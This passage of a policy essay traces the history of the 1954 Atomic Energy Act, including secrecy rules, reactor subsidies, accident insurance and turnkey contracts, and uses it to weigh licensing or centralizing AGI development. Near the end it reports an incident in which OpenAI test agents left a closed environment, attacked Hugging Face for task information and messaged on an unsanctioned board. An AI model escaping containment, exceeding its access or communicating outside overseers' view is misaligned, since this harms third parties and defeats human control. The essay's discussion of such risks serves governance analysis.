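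The strongest criticism of Atoms for Peace therefore concerns its timing. The United States released separation chemistry and trained foreign specialists before a working inspection system existed. It could later stop fuel deliveries, as it did at Tarapur, but it could not take back what people had learned. In 1978 Congress made the terms much stricter by requiring most countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear activities before they could receive American reactors or fuel.

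### Born secret today

The government tested the rule of automatic secrecy in court in 1979. Howard Morland, a journalist, had used interviews and public sources to write an article for The Progressive magazine on how a hydrogen bomb works. The Department of Energy argued that he had combined known facts in a way that disclosed new concepts, and a federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily blocked publication. In September a newspaper printed a letter in which Chuck Hansen, an amateur researcher, gave similar information. The government dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on the question.

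Congress has never settled the question either. In the volume that includes Hewlett's study, Representative Paul McCloskey complained that the government was using the threat of prosecution to restrain scientists while conceding that a prosecution would probably fail. Enforcement was also inconsistent. In 1978 the department classified a paper that Dmitri Rotow, a Harvard student, had based on a document from the public library at Los Alamos.

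The same definition may now apply to artificial intelligence. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI "Born Secret"?*, argue that if a language model produces instructions for a nuclear weapon, the text may be Restricted Data even if the model assembled it from public sources. If a company runs the model on its own computers, they think the secret might be limited to the outputs, which the company can filter. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, users can remove the filters, and the weights themselves might then have been secret since training.

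The first step follows from the AEC's old reading of "all data", but holding a developer liable would be harder. Under the Act, a person who communicates Restricted Data commits a crime only if they intend to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or have reason to believe the data will be used that way. The Act's definition of a person includes companies but not software, so the government would have to prove this about a developer or user. Zhang and Henderson suggest that AI companies' public warnings about nuclear risks could serve as evidence. That would give companies a reason to stop looking for such risks, or at least stop publishing what they find.

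Zhang and Henderson also see a high chance that courts would find a model's nuclear outputs unlawful. Their estimate is too confident because it relies heavily on one preliminary ruling that no appeals court upheld or reversed. Free speech is another obstacle. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They expect courts to let the government classify AI research only if publication would pose a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. If they are right, the government would have a better chance of stopping the release of weights containing a workable bomb design than of suppressing a paper on how to train models.

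Developers without clearances also cannot know exactly which answers would reveal a secret, because the detailed guides to what is secret are often classified. Zhang and Henderson note that private talks with the government may suit a few large companies but not smaller ones, and they call for clear thresholds and a regular process for testing models. They add that the Act might override state laws on nuclear information from AI, such as parts of California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Restricted Data covers only nuclear subjects, so it would not include a model's instructions for making a biological weapon or attacking a computer network.

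## What private industry built, and who bore the cost and risk

By early 1955 an American company could apply for a reactor license, lease fuel and see secret reactor data, but few companies were willing to pay for a power station. Coal was plentiful, and utility executives expected nuclear electricity to cost much more than electricity from coal for years. When AEC chairman Lewis Strauss said in 1954 that nuclear power could become "too cheap to meter", he was, according to Mazuzan and Walker, describing a long-range hope and knew how much investment it would require. In 1957 an American Management Association symposium concluded that the industry was unlikely to offer quick profits for a decade.

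Congress had ruled out the simplest remedy, which was to help pay for the plants. Section 169 of the 1954 Act, headed "No Subsidy", barred the AEC from spending its money on building or operating licensed reactors, except through contracts under section 31, which let the agency pay outsiders for research. The AEC could therefore pay for research on whether fuel rods would survive inside a utility's reactor, though not for the reactor's concrete. The exception was large because every early plant was partly an experiment.

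### The Power Demonstration Reactor Program

The AEC announced its Power Demonstration Reactor Program in January 1955. It offered to waive its charge for leased fuel for seven years, do agreed research in its own laboratories for free, and pay companies a fixed sum for further research on their designs. For the hypothetical plant in the earlier account of fuel, the waiver alone would have been worth about $2.1 million.

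Because the sum was fixed, the company had to cover any overruns. The AEC could also share what it learned with other firms, which helped it answer the charge that it was favoring one of them. When choosing among proposals, its selection board considered how much financial risk each company would take and what assurance it gave that it would not abandon the project.

Four groups applied for aid by the deadline of April 1, 1955. One, led by Commonwealth Edison of Chicago, withdrew its request that August and went ahead privately with a plant at Dresden, Illinois. Yankee Atomic Electric, a company owned by New England utilities, proposed a reactor at Rowe, Massachusetts, and Detroit Edison's group proposed the Fermi breeder. The fourth applicant, a public power district in Nebraska, wanted a sodium-cooled reactor at Hallam but could not take on the financial risk. After two years of negotiation,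 the AEC agreed to own the reactor.

Small utilities and rural cooperatives complained that the terms suited only large companies. In response, the AEC opened a second round in September 1955 for plants of 5 to 40 megawatts. The AEC would pay for the reactor and own it, while the utility supplied the site and the generating equipment. Government ownership avoided a conflict with section 169. Seven organizations applied, including the University of Florida, but only two projects, at Elk River, Minnesota, and Piqua, Ohio, survived the negotiations. Most of the utilities were unwilling to take on the remaining risk, even with the government buying the reactor.

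In the third round, in January 1957, the Atomic Energy Commission returned to private financing and asked for more advanced designs. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had been pressing for a bigger program, continued to watch this one closely. Its *Review of Proposals Under Power Demonstration Program* (1957) records a hearing that Chet Holifield chaired that September.

These were the main plants from the first two rounds and the original third round:

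| Plant | Round | Design | Owner of the reactor | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yankee, Massachusetts | 1 | Pressurized ordinary water | Private | 1991 |
| Fermi, Michigan | 1 | Sodium-cooled breeder | Private | 1972 |
| Hallam, Nebraska | 1 | Graphite moderator, sodium coolant | AEC | 1964 |
| Elk River, Minnesota | 2 | Boiling ordinary water | AEC | 1968 |
| Piqua, Ohio | 2 | Organic liquid as moderator and coolant | AEC | 1966 |
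| Parr, South Carolina | 3 | Heavy water in pressure tubes | Private | 1967 |
| Big Rock Point, Michigan | 3 | Boiling ordinary water | Private | 1997 |
| Pathfinder, South Dakota | 3 | Boiling water with nuclear superheater | Private | 1967 |
| Peach Bottom 1, Pennsylvania | 3 | High-temperature gas-cooled | Private | 1974 |

Only Yankee and Big Rock Point ran for more than ten years, and both used ordinary water. The program was a poor investment as a way of building power stations, but it was more useful as a series of trials, because small plants showed fairly cheaply which designs gave trouble. In August 1962 the AEC stopped looking for new ideas and invited proposals for large stations using proven reactors. The program ended the following year.

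### Shippingport, Yankee and Dresden

Three early power stations show how the division of costs changed. The AEC owned the reactor at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, because it had begun the project under the 1946 Act, which did not allow private ownership. Yankee and Dresden were both private plants, but Yankee received federal help and Dresden's owner declined it. The costs below are approximate.

| | Shippingport | Yankee | Dresden |
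|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor maker | Westinghouse | Westinghouse | General Electric |
| Electrical capacity | 60 megawatts | 175 megawatts | 200 megawatts |
| Construction cost | $72 million | $39 million | $51 million |
| Who paid | AEC for most of the reactor; Duquesne Light for the site, the turbine plant and $5 million of the reactor cost | Yankee's owners, with about $5 million of AEC research and free use of fuel | Commonwealth Edison and its partners |
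| First chain reaction | December 1957 | August 1960 | October 1959 |

Shippingport cost several times as much per kilowatt as the private plants, but this does not prove that private companies built reactors more efficiently, because the plants had different purposes. Shippingport was the country's first full-scale nuclear power station, and Admiral Hyman Rickover's naval group ran the project partly to develop fuel and components that others could use. Westinghouse could then use the experience it had gained at public expense to design Yankee.

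Duquesne Light operated the plant, sold the electricity and paid the AEC for steam at a price equivalent to about 8 mills (0.8 cents) per kilowatt-hour, far below what the steam cost to produce. The AEC accepted the loss to get a working station and data that any manufacturer could study.

Dresden was the strongest evidence that private companies would build nuclear plants without government aid. General Electric agreed to supply the plant for a fixed $45 million and lost money on the contract. But the design relied on government work. In 1946 the company had taken over the Hanford reactors, and in return the government agreed to give it an atomic laboratory near its headquarters in Schenectady, New York. Its engineers learned reactor design there on a Navy program.

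Scientists at Argonne, a government laboratory, had shown that water could safely boil inside a reactor. In tests in Idaho that began in 1953, they deliberately pushed a small reactor to destruction and found that the steam it produced slowed the chain reaction. General Electric could therefore send steam from the reactor to the turbine without the costly steam generators that Westinghouse's design needed. General Electric developed the idea at its own laboratory in Vallecitos, California, where it received the first operating license for a privately owned reactor in August 1957.

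Consolidated Edison of New York also refused aid because its managers disliked government interference. The 265-megawatt plant it built at Indian Point, 24 miles north of New York City, began operating in 1962. The final cost was roughly double the first estimate, and the company had to absorb the difference or recover it from customers.

According to Buck, by the end of 1957 companies were taking part in nine independent or cooperative projects that would together produce almost 800,000 kilowatts by the mid-1960s. The AEC was running seven experimental reactors of its own.

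### The fight over government-built reactors

Democrats on the Joint Committee thought that this was too slow and that companies were concentrating on one or two designs. In 1956 Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee and Holifield proposed that the AEC build and operate several large prototypes of different types, for about $400 million, while private projects continued.

Gore told his colleagues that the country was in a race and that anything but victory would be "a disastrous defeat". Britain was about to open Calder Hall, and the Soviet Union had been supplying electricity to its grid from a small reactor since 1954. Holifield argued that only a crash government effort could put the United States ahead. He also wanted the first large reactors built on isolated federal land, where an accident would harm fewer people.

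Strauss replied that the civilian program was already doing far more than anyone had reason to expect in 1954. He and the Eisenhower administration believed that private companies could best develop atomic power. Thomas Murray was the only AEC commissioner who supported the bill. Its opponents still worried that government prototypes would become government power stations, which section 44 had been written to prevent.

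The Senate passed the bill on July 12, 1956, by 49 votes to 40. In the House, Republicans joined Democrats from coal states, who did not want any kind of atomic power. On July 24 the House voted 203 to 191 to send the bill back to committee, which killed it for the session. The next morning Eisenhower told Republican leaders that he would have vetoed it.

Neither side had much evidence at that point. The AEC had signed its contract with Yankee only in June, and none of the large private plants was running. Strauss was right that companies would finish them, and both Dresden and Yankee were producing power by the end of 1960. But Gore and Holifield were right that private owners would not pay for a wide range of designs. The AEC itself had to buy the reactors at Hallam, Elk River and Piqua, which were smaller prototypes much like those the bill called for.

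### Insurance against a reactor accident

The Democrats had paired the Gore-Holifield bill with a bill on accident liability that the industry badly wanted. When the government owned every reactor, it insured itself. Section 53e of the 1954 Act required licensees to hold the United States harmless for any damage caused by their use of leased fuel. If people injured in an accident sued the government because it owned the fuel, the licensee would have to cover the loss.

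Francis McCune of General Electric warned the Joint Committee in 1954 that a major accident could cost more than all the assets of a contractor or its insurer. He acknowledged that it was awkward to ask for protection against such losses while industry was also asking for freedom from government control. The following year, Holifield complained that after hearing for so long that private enterprise was ready, he now saw companies "putting their big toe in the water" and asking for an incentive.

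The AEC gave ten insurance executives security clearances to study the problem of insuring reactors. They reported in June 1955 that a catastrophe was a remote possibility but would be more serious than any known in industry. Insurers normally set rates from records of past accidents, but there were almost none for reactors. No single company could take on the risk, so the insurers formed three pools, which by May 1956 expected to offer about $60 million to $65 million in total coverage for each plant. The most insurers had ever offered another industry was $15 million.

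In January 1956 a panel advising the Joint Committee, led by newspaper publisher Robert McKinney, called a federal insurance program a threat to private atomic enterprise and advised using it only as a last resort. The panel thought the industry had two or three years to find its own solution. But the companies became more insistent on a solution as their plans advanced. Hudson Searing of Consolidated Edison had said in 1955 that the lack of insurance would not stop his company. By March 1956 he said the company would build Indian Point but not put fuel in the reactor until someone solved the insurance problem.

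### Choosing a limit

The AEC proposed that the government cover all damage above the private insurance, with no ceiling. Its staff argued that nobody could calculate a realistic limit and that a limit might leave victims without enough compensation. Senator Clinton Anderson, who had once run an insurance agency, thought Congress would never approve an unlimited commitment. He suggested a limit of $500 million. James Ramey, the Joint Committee's staff director, had proposed that figure with no technical basis, as the halfway point between zero and $1 billion.

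Commissioner Willard Libby weakened the AEC's case by giving the committee fairly low estimates of property damage. For a reactor producing 100,000 kilowatts of heat, he put the worst case at $50 million to $200 million. Anderson then asked why the AEC could not accept a $500 million limit. In June the AEC sent corrected figures based on electrical output. A complete release from a 200,000-kilowatt plant, the size of Dresden, might cause $180 million to $900 million in damage. The upper estimate was well above the planned coverage, but the committee did not change the limit.

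Representative Melvin Price of Illinois introduced the House version, and the measure became known as the Price-Anderson bill. After the Gore-Holifield bill failed, the Democratic leaders did not bring Price-Anderson to a vote in 1956.

### The worst case in WASH-740

The delay gave the AEC time to commission a proper study of reactor accidents from its Brookhaven laboratory in New York. The study, known by its document number, WASH-740, reached the Joint Committee in March 1957. WASH-740 described a hypothetical reactor of 100 to 200 electrical megawatts, about 30 miles from a large city, that had run for 180 days and built up a full load of radioactive waste in its core. It then considered what would happen if half of this waste escaped into the air in different kinds of weather.

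Under the most favorable conditions, nobody outside the plant would die or be injured, and property damage would be about $500,000. Under the least favorable, about 3,400 people would die, 43,000 would be injured, and damage would reach about $7 billion. The researchers warned that these were rough approximations and that worse combinations of conditions were possible.

The likelihood of such an accident was much less certain. Many experts refused to guess. Those who did guess gave figures from one chance in 100,000 to one in a billion a year for each reactor. The study said these figures had "no demonstrable basis in fact".

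It nevertheless used the most pessimistic estimate to calculate the risk. If the country had 100 reactors, there would be one such accident every 1,000 years on average. At 3,000 deaths each, that comes to three deaths a year, or a yearly risk of about one in 50 million for each American, compared with about one in 5,000 for dying in a car accident. The comparison was reassuring but somewhat misleading, because it spread the risk over the whole population, and people living near reactors would bear most of it.

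### How the Price-Anderson Act divided the loss

McCune told the committee that month that General Electric would stop work on Dresden if Congress did not act. The House had trouble keeping a quorum during the debate and passed the bill by voice vote. Eisenhower signed it on September 2, 1957. Anderson had supported the bill in return for the licensing reforms that followed the Fermi dispute.

Under the act, the owner of a large reactor had to buy all the private insurance available, at first $60 million. The government would pay the next $500 million in damages, and nobody would be liable for more than the total of $560 million. The protection also covered the companies that designed the plant and supplied its parts.

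If an accident caused $300 million of damage to the public, the insurance pools would pay $60 million and the government $240 million, and neither the utility nor the manufacturer would pay anything further. If the damage was $7 billion, the injured would share $560 million, or eight cents for each dollar lost, unless Congress voted more.

Reactor owners paid very little for the federal layer of insurance cover. The insurance pools quoted Dresden a premium of $250,000 a year and charged power reactors at least $1,000 for each additional $1 million of cover. At that minimum rate, another $500 million would have cost $500,000 a year. The government charged $30 a year for each 1,000 kilowatts of heat the reactor could produce, or about $19,000 for Dresden. The government's layer was less likely to be needed than the insurers', but this can hardly explain the whole difference. The fee therefore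 still left owners with a subsidy, although the Bureau of the Budget had insisted on charging one because free protection would be a subsidy.

Holifield, who voted against the bill in committee, called it a substantial subsidy and feared that it would encourage utilities to build near cities. He proposed barring a license whenever the AEC's safety advisers reported unfavorably, but the House rejected the amendment. Unions fighting the Fermi plant argued that companies wanted insurance to cover their own carelessness. A company that pays no more than its premium for harm to others does have less reason to be careful, although after an accident it would still lose an uninsured reactor and probably its reputation.

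Critics also objected that the limit took away victims' right to sue for their full losses. That right would have been worth less than it appeared, because a company like Yankee Atomic owned little besides its reactor, which would be worthless after a serious accident. The act probably left the public better protected against a loss of a few hundred million dollars, but if the loss reached several billion, the ceiling left victims with most of the cost and only a promise that Congress would consider the matter.

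In 1964 and 1965, Brookhaven revised WASH-740, its 1957 study of reactor accidents, for the much larger reactors that utilities were then planning. The working papers for the revision contained estimates of up to 45,000 deaths, and the AEC hurt its credibility by not releasing them until 1973. In 1978 the Supreme Court upheld the Price-Anderson Act's ceiling on liability for nuclear accidents, reasoning that it was a rational way to encourage private investment and that Congress had promised to take further action after a disaster.

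The arrangement has since become less of a burden on taxpayers. In 1975 Congress began replacing the federal indemnity with a system in which all reactor owners contribute after a serious accident at any reactor. The system now provides about $16 billion, and in 2024 Congress extended it to the end of 2065. The largest test so far was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, after which the private insurance pools paid about $71 million. The government has never had to pay a claim for a commercial power reactor.

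### The fixed-price orders

On December 12, 1963, Jersey Central Power and Light announced that it had ordered a large reactor for Oyster Creek, New Jersey. The company published figures showing that the plant would compete with coal. Buck describes it as the first nuclear station that an American utility chose on purely economic grounds and without government assistance. President Lyndon Johnson called it an "economic breakthrough".

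General Electric had agreed to deliver the complete plant for about $66 million, with adjustments only for inflation. People in the industry called this a turnkey contract, because the customer had only to turn the key to start the plant. The utility did not bear the risk of cost overruns, which had discouraged many applicants in the demonstration program. Westinghouse soon made similar offers, and by 1966 the two companies had sold about a dozen plants this way.

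Later estimates put General Electric's and Westinghouse's combined losses on their early plants at as much as $1 billion, far more than the AEC had paid toward any of the demonstration plants. Both companies had underestimated the labor and materials that the larger plants would need. They had also accepted low prices to win early orders, which each hoped would bring experience, repeat customers and profits on later plants.

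The manufacturers bore the risk of these fixed-price contracts themselves, and no federal program required them to. But many utilities mistook the fixed prices for evidence of what a reactor cost to build. In 1966 and 1967, while Oyster Creek was still under construction, utilities ordered about 50 more reactors. General Electric had by then stopped offering turnkey terms, so most of these buyers would have to pay for overruns themselves.

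Government forecasters shared this enthusiasm. In 1962 the AEC predicted 40,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 1980, and in 1967 it doubled that figure. By Buck's count, utilities had 233 units running, under construction or on order by the end of 1974.

Plants begun in 1966 and 1967 cost about twice their original estimates, even after allowing for inflation, and later plants exceeded their estimates by even more. New safety requirements, high interest rates in the 1970s, and inexperienced builders all contributed to the increase. Demand for electricity grew much more slowly after the oil embargo of 1973. Utilities canceled more than 100 reactor orders and finished none of the reactors they ordered between 1974 and the end of the century.

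### Two dominant manufacturers

General Electric and Westinghouse sold nearly every large power reactor that American utilities ordered before 1966. Two boiler makers, Babcock & Wilcox and Combustion Engineering, then won some of the business, but General Electric and Westinghouse had designed 83 of the 104 reactors operating in the United States in 2000.

Their government work had given them an early lead, and the fixed-price orders made it harder for others to catch up. A smaller company could not afford to lose tens of millions of dollars on its first few plants, and a utility would not trust a fixed-price offer from a supplier that might go bankrupt before finishing the plant. Allis-Chalmers, which had built the Elk River and Pathfinder reactors, left the business in the 1960s.

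Atomic policy was only one reason General Electric and Westinghouse dominated the reactor business. They already dominated the American market for large turbines and generators, and they knew the utilities well. In December 1960 both pleaded guilty to fixing prices for heavy electrical equipment. A more even distribution of atomic contracts would have given the boiler makers a better start, but it would probably not have produced many equal competitors, because large reactors are expensive to design and there were always too few buyers to support more than a few suppliers.

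### How private the industry was

Companies owned and operated nearly all the commercial plants, chose their designs and raised most of the money to build them. The industry was private by the standard Congress set in section 169, but it depended on inventions the government had paid for. By 1962 the AEC had spent more than $1 billion on civilian reactors, perhaps twice what industry had invested. The AEC had also built the enrichment plants for the weapons program, and it bought civilian plutonium for well above its value as fuel.

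The government also bore the risks that were hardest to price. Besides the accident indemnity, it eventually accepted responsibility for used fuel. In 1982 Congress required the Department of Energy to start taking the fuel away in 1998, in return for a fee on nuclear electricity. The department still has no place to put it, and the government has paid utilities more than $10 billion in damages for the delay.

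Companies often passed the costs they did accept on to the public. Most electric companies were local monopolies, and state regulators let them charge enough to cover their reasonable expenses and earn a return on their investment. When a reactor cost twice the estimate, customers usually paid. Shareholders bore more of the losses in the 1980s, when regulators began to reject some of the spending as imprudent. Manufacturers could not pass on overruns under their fixed-price turnkey contracts, so the early plants built under those contracts were the most fully private part of the enterprise.

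### Would a slower or more public program have done better?

The main argument for going more slowly is that reactors grew so quickly in size. Dresden produced about 200 megawatts. In 1966 the Tennessee Valley Authority ordered reactors of more than 1,000 megawatts each, before any utility had operated a commercial water-cooled plant of even half that size. Many problems appeared only during construction, when dozens of similar plants were already being built and each needed the same expensive changes. If utilities had waited for results from Oyster Creek, which started up in 1969, they would have had much better estimates and probably abandoned fewer projects.

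A delay would have had drawbacks too. Utilities would have burned more coal in the meantime, with serious effects on health, and the manufacturers might have given up without new orders. Some of the reactors ordered in the rush also proved reliable and cheap to run for decades. But a pause of a few years between increases in reactor size would have left time for most of these benefits. No one was in a good position to require such a pause. The AEC had the engineers and the data, but both it and the Joint Committee wanted the industry to grow.

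The record of government ownership is less consistent, since a state can build a good design many times but can also stay with a bad one for longer than a private company could afford. Canada's state-owned reactor company developed a successful heavy-water design, which a public utility in Ontario used on a large scale. France's state electricity company adopted Westinghouse's technology and then built more than 50 reactors in a few standard models, quickly and at moderate cost. Britain's program was also publicly owned, but the station ordered at Dungeness in 1965 did not produce electricity until 1983.

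The Gore-Holifield reactors would probably have given the United States more information about large plants by the early 1960s, before the utilities had to choose a reactor type. That information would have been worth a good part of the $400 million. The reactors would have been less likely to change the utilities' choice, because the Navy's work had already put water-cooled designs far ahead and the alternatives the AEC funded mostly failed. The greater benefit would have been construction cost figures that did not come from a company trying to sell reactors.

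## Could a single AGI project be opened in the same way?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds human ability at every kind of mental work. If the United States put AGI development under one government-controlled project and barred or absorbed rival efforts, Congress could later pass a law like the 1954 Act. The government would then license companies to build and run such systems and keep whatever it judged too dangerous to share.

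The plan might appeal to people who fear both a race between companies and permanent government control. A single project could stop for safety reasons without losing ground to a domestic competitor, and the later law would end the monopoly. But the project's founders could not guarantee that the law would pass.

### How writers on a single project expect it to end

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how such a project might limit its own dangers, without taking a position on whether the government should start one.

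She points out that a President might create the project without a new law. The Defense Production Act lets the executive branch make companies accept defense contracts and gives the President some control over scarce supplies. If the government took most of the advanced computer chips this way, nobody else could train a leading model, even though the AI companies would still belong to their shareholders. Experts dispute whether the President could go this far without Congress or the courts. A monopoly that began this way would also have no rules for ending it, whereas the 1946 Act described how civilian use might begin.

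Most of Hastings-Woodhouse's plan concerns safety inside the project. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts, appointed much as the President appoints members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The board could bar the project from training a model at a larger scale than before, or from using a finished model for its own research. Irreversible decisions would need more than a simple majority. The same limits would apply to all the work, so no team could get ahead by being less careful.

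She wants the project's leaders to plan for its "end-state" from the beginning, by which she mainly means relations with other countries. The leaders would have to decide how to use a decisive lead without resorting to violence, provoking an attack or taking away rival states' sovereignty. She gives no date or procedure for closing the project or licensing companies, and she leaves the wider problem of concentrated power outside her report. That limit is reasonable for a study of safety features, but it leaves a large gap, because the board would have no instructions for what to do after the emergency.

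Two works from Forethought, a research organization in Oxford, deal more directly with power. In 2024 Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson asked whether the West should have only one AGI project. They thought the answer was very unclear but leaned against centralization, mainly because it would increase the risk of a few people gaining too much power. In 2025 William MacAskill and Hadshar proposed Intelsat, the international organization that owned the first global system of communications satellites, as a model for an international AGI project. They considered it a useful alternative to the Manhattan Project model because AGI would probably have mostly commercial uses.

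Intelsat was also a monopoly that ended. The United States and its partners founded it in 1964 under interim agreements, with an American company, Comsat, as manager and majority owner. Permanent agreements took effect in 1973 and reduced American control. Intelsat became a private company in 2001, and by then competitors had their own satellites. The founders had agreed to renegotiate while the United States still held most of the power. Congress also expected to revise the 1946 Act but set no date.

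### Washington in late 2026

In late 2026 the United States has no AGI monopoly to open, because private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead the field. Licenses in 1954 gave companies access to a technology that had been closed to them, whereas a license requirement for AI would restrict companies that already develop it without one.

President Donald Trump has avoided such a requirement. On June 2, 2026, he signed an executive order asking companies to let the government test their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. According to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), an earlier version allowed 90 days, and Trump delayed signing because he feared slowing American companies competing with China. The administration had become more worried about security in April, when Anthropic limited the release of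 its Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit software flaws.

Participation is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in its section on testing authorizes mandatory licensing. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* calls this an explicit prohibition on licensing. That overstates the clause, which keeps officials from reading a license requirement into the order but leaves Congress free to pass one.

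The order also lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which systems count as a "covered frontier model", based on classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer may therefore not know exactly what makes a system qualify, much as companies in the 1950s could not read all the rules on what was secret.

Some Republicans have gone further and accepted partial public ownership. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) accused them of hypocrisy for giving the federal government stakes in private companies after years of calling Democrats socialists. Conservatives had made a similar exception for atomic energy in 1946. But owning shares in one company does not stop others from competing with it, so these stakes are very different from a single AGI project.

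In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer opposes any kind of government control of AI and observes that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or public ownership in the name of safety, security or jobs. The atomic case only partly supports him, because Congress gave up the federal monopoly on reactors after eight years but kept the one on weapons, which still stands.

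The strictest proposal in Congress is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont that would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and make companies suspend advanced work until regulators set safety requirements. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that it would also permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the human brain in most functions or could threaten humanity. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* adds that the suspension would cover models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a level the largest models reached in 2023, and that violators could face 20 years in prison.

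The bill and its House companion were still in committee when Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Sanders plans to revive it in January 2027, though Trump could veto it.

Representative Pramila Jayapal of Washington State has proposed a framework closer to the 1954 Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that the framework, which is not yet a bill, would require every AI company to hold a federal charter and renew it every ten years. Congress would approve charters for companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority would approve the rest. High-risk systems would have to pass tests in isolated government facilities before release.

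Under Jayapal's proposal, a company could own AI systems or the infrastructure they run on, but not both. Congress made a similar division in 1954, when it let companies own reactors while the government supplied the fuel. Jayapal has not yet defined "AI company", so it is unclear how many businesses would need a charter.

### Is the atomic comparison useful?

In *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025), Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington policy institute, argue that the 1954 Act is a good model. They say a country facing a powerful rival needs one clear, central set of rules that encourages commercial development. They think the Act helped the United States safely innovate and lead in civilian and military nuclear technology for generations.

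They are right that companies benefited from dealing with one federal agency. An AI company facing different laws in fifty states might well prefer the arrangement utilities had in 1955. But they describe what followed too favorably. The agency promoted the industry as well as regulating it, the boom in reactor orders ended in mass cancellations, and the country lost its lead in uranium enrichment. The case supports central rules more than it supports the agency Congress put in charge of them.

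Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, reject the comparison between AI and nuclear technology for three reasons. AI is useful almost everywhere, while the most important use of nuclear technology is in weapons. AI has no ingredient as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium. Even an old bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

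They argue mainly against an international agency to stop the spread of AI, and some of their argument is weaker against a domestic license. They would rather learn from bodies such as the Food and Drug Administration, but that agency practices a strict form of licensing when it decides whether a company may sell a new drug. They also accept that superintelligence, if anyone built it, might give its owner a lasting advantage, and a government would be most likely to set up a single AGI project if it expected such an advantage. Their point about ingredients is harder to answer, because almost everything the AEC did depended on controlling the fuel.

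In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, a War on the Rocks article, Gibbons (2026) accepts the comparison in one respect, which is that both technologies can leave one person to make a decision that might harm millions. Voters choose the President, who can face impeachment, whereas the head of an AI company answers mainly to investors. This is an argument for public oversight, and it could support a government project as well as regulation.

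Her objection concerns custody. The armed forces keep nuclear weapons under guard, while AI companies earn money by distributing their products widely and quickly. She also cites an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing left a supposedly closed environment and attacked the company Hugging Face to get information they needed for their task. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board they were not supposed to have. Guards can protect uranium by watching the people around it, but a government project, like a company, would also have to control what an advanced model does.

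Hatz (2025) offers a general reply to such objections in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. She reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many do not depend on a close resemblance. We can still learn from a policy that worked for uranium but would fail for software, if it is clear why it would fail. Hatz also co-wrote a series of blog posts on Eisenhower's program, *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is more urgent than designing international frameworks. The 1954 Act is more relevant to that task than the treaties that usually dominate comparisons between AI and nuclear technology.

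### The 1954 controls and their nearest equivalents

The comparison from here on is an inference from the record of the 1954 Act, not a summary of what these writers propose.

| Control in atomic energy | Nearest equivalent for AGI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership of fissile material | Control of advanced chips and model weights | Weights are easy to copy |
| Leased fuel | Access to models on government computers | The customer never holds the model |
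| Public ownership of contractors' inventions | Public ownership of methods the project paid for | Much of the value lies in know-how |
| Restricted Data | Secrecy for training methods | Much of the science is already public |
| Monopoly of weapons | Monopoly of military models | The same model can serve both purposes |

Fissile material was useful to regulators because both reactors and bombs needed it. AI has no single equivalent. A developer needs large numbers of chips to train a model, but the capability that others might misuse is in the model's weights.

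A rough calculation shows how differently the two would have to be controlled:

**Chip-days needed = total operations ÷ (useful operations per chip per second × 86,400)**

If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, training a model at the limit in Sanders's bill, 10^25 operations, would take about 289,000 chip-days, or 10,000 chips working for 29 days. If the finished model has a trillion weights and stores each in one byte, it fills about 1,000 gigabytes, which thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold. Inspectors could find the 10,000-chip installation by its size and use of electricity, but they would have little chance of finding the one with thirteen chips.

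The government could therefore license training more easily than use, at least while training needs so many chips. As Horowitz and Kahn note, one company in Taiwan makes most of the most advanced chips, using machines from a single Dutch supplier. But smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of restricted chips to China. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a developer needs, so an agency that never lowered its limit would gradually lose control of the field.

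Inspection inside a data center is also harder than inspection of a reactor. Hastings-Woodhouse observes that permitted and forbidden computations leave no physical traces that distinguish them. She recommends research on chips with built-in controls. Some would work only with a current license, which would give a regulator a power similar to the AEC's power to recall fuel. Others would not work in large clusters. A study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated that such chips might take several years to develop and introduce. Millions of chips without these controls are already in use.

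### Leasing a model instead of selling it

The closest equivalent to a fuel lease would be access to a model that stays on government computers. A hospital or software company would send questions over a network, receive answers and pay for each use. If it broke the rules, the government could cut off its access at once. This would be safer than the AEC's leases, under which utilities physically held significant amounts of uranium.

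A later step could copy toll enrichment, in which utilities brought their own uranium to a government plant. An AI company would bring its own data and design, and the government would train the model for a fee on computers it controlled. The company could own the trained model commercially without removing its weights from those computers.

Both arrangements would make companies dependent on one supplier, as the fuel leases did. A government that hosted the leading model would see its customers' questions, which might reveal a new drug or a plan for a merger. Congress would need to set limits like the one in section 103, which restricted how the AEC could use a licensee's technical information.

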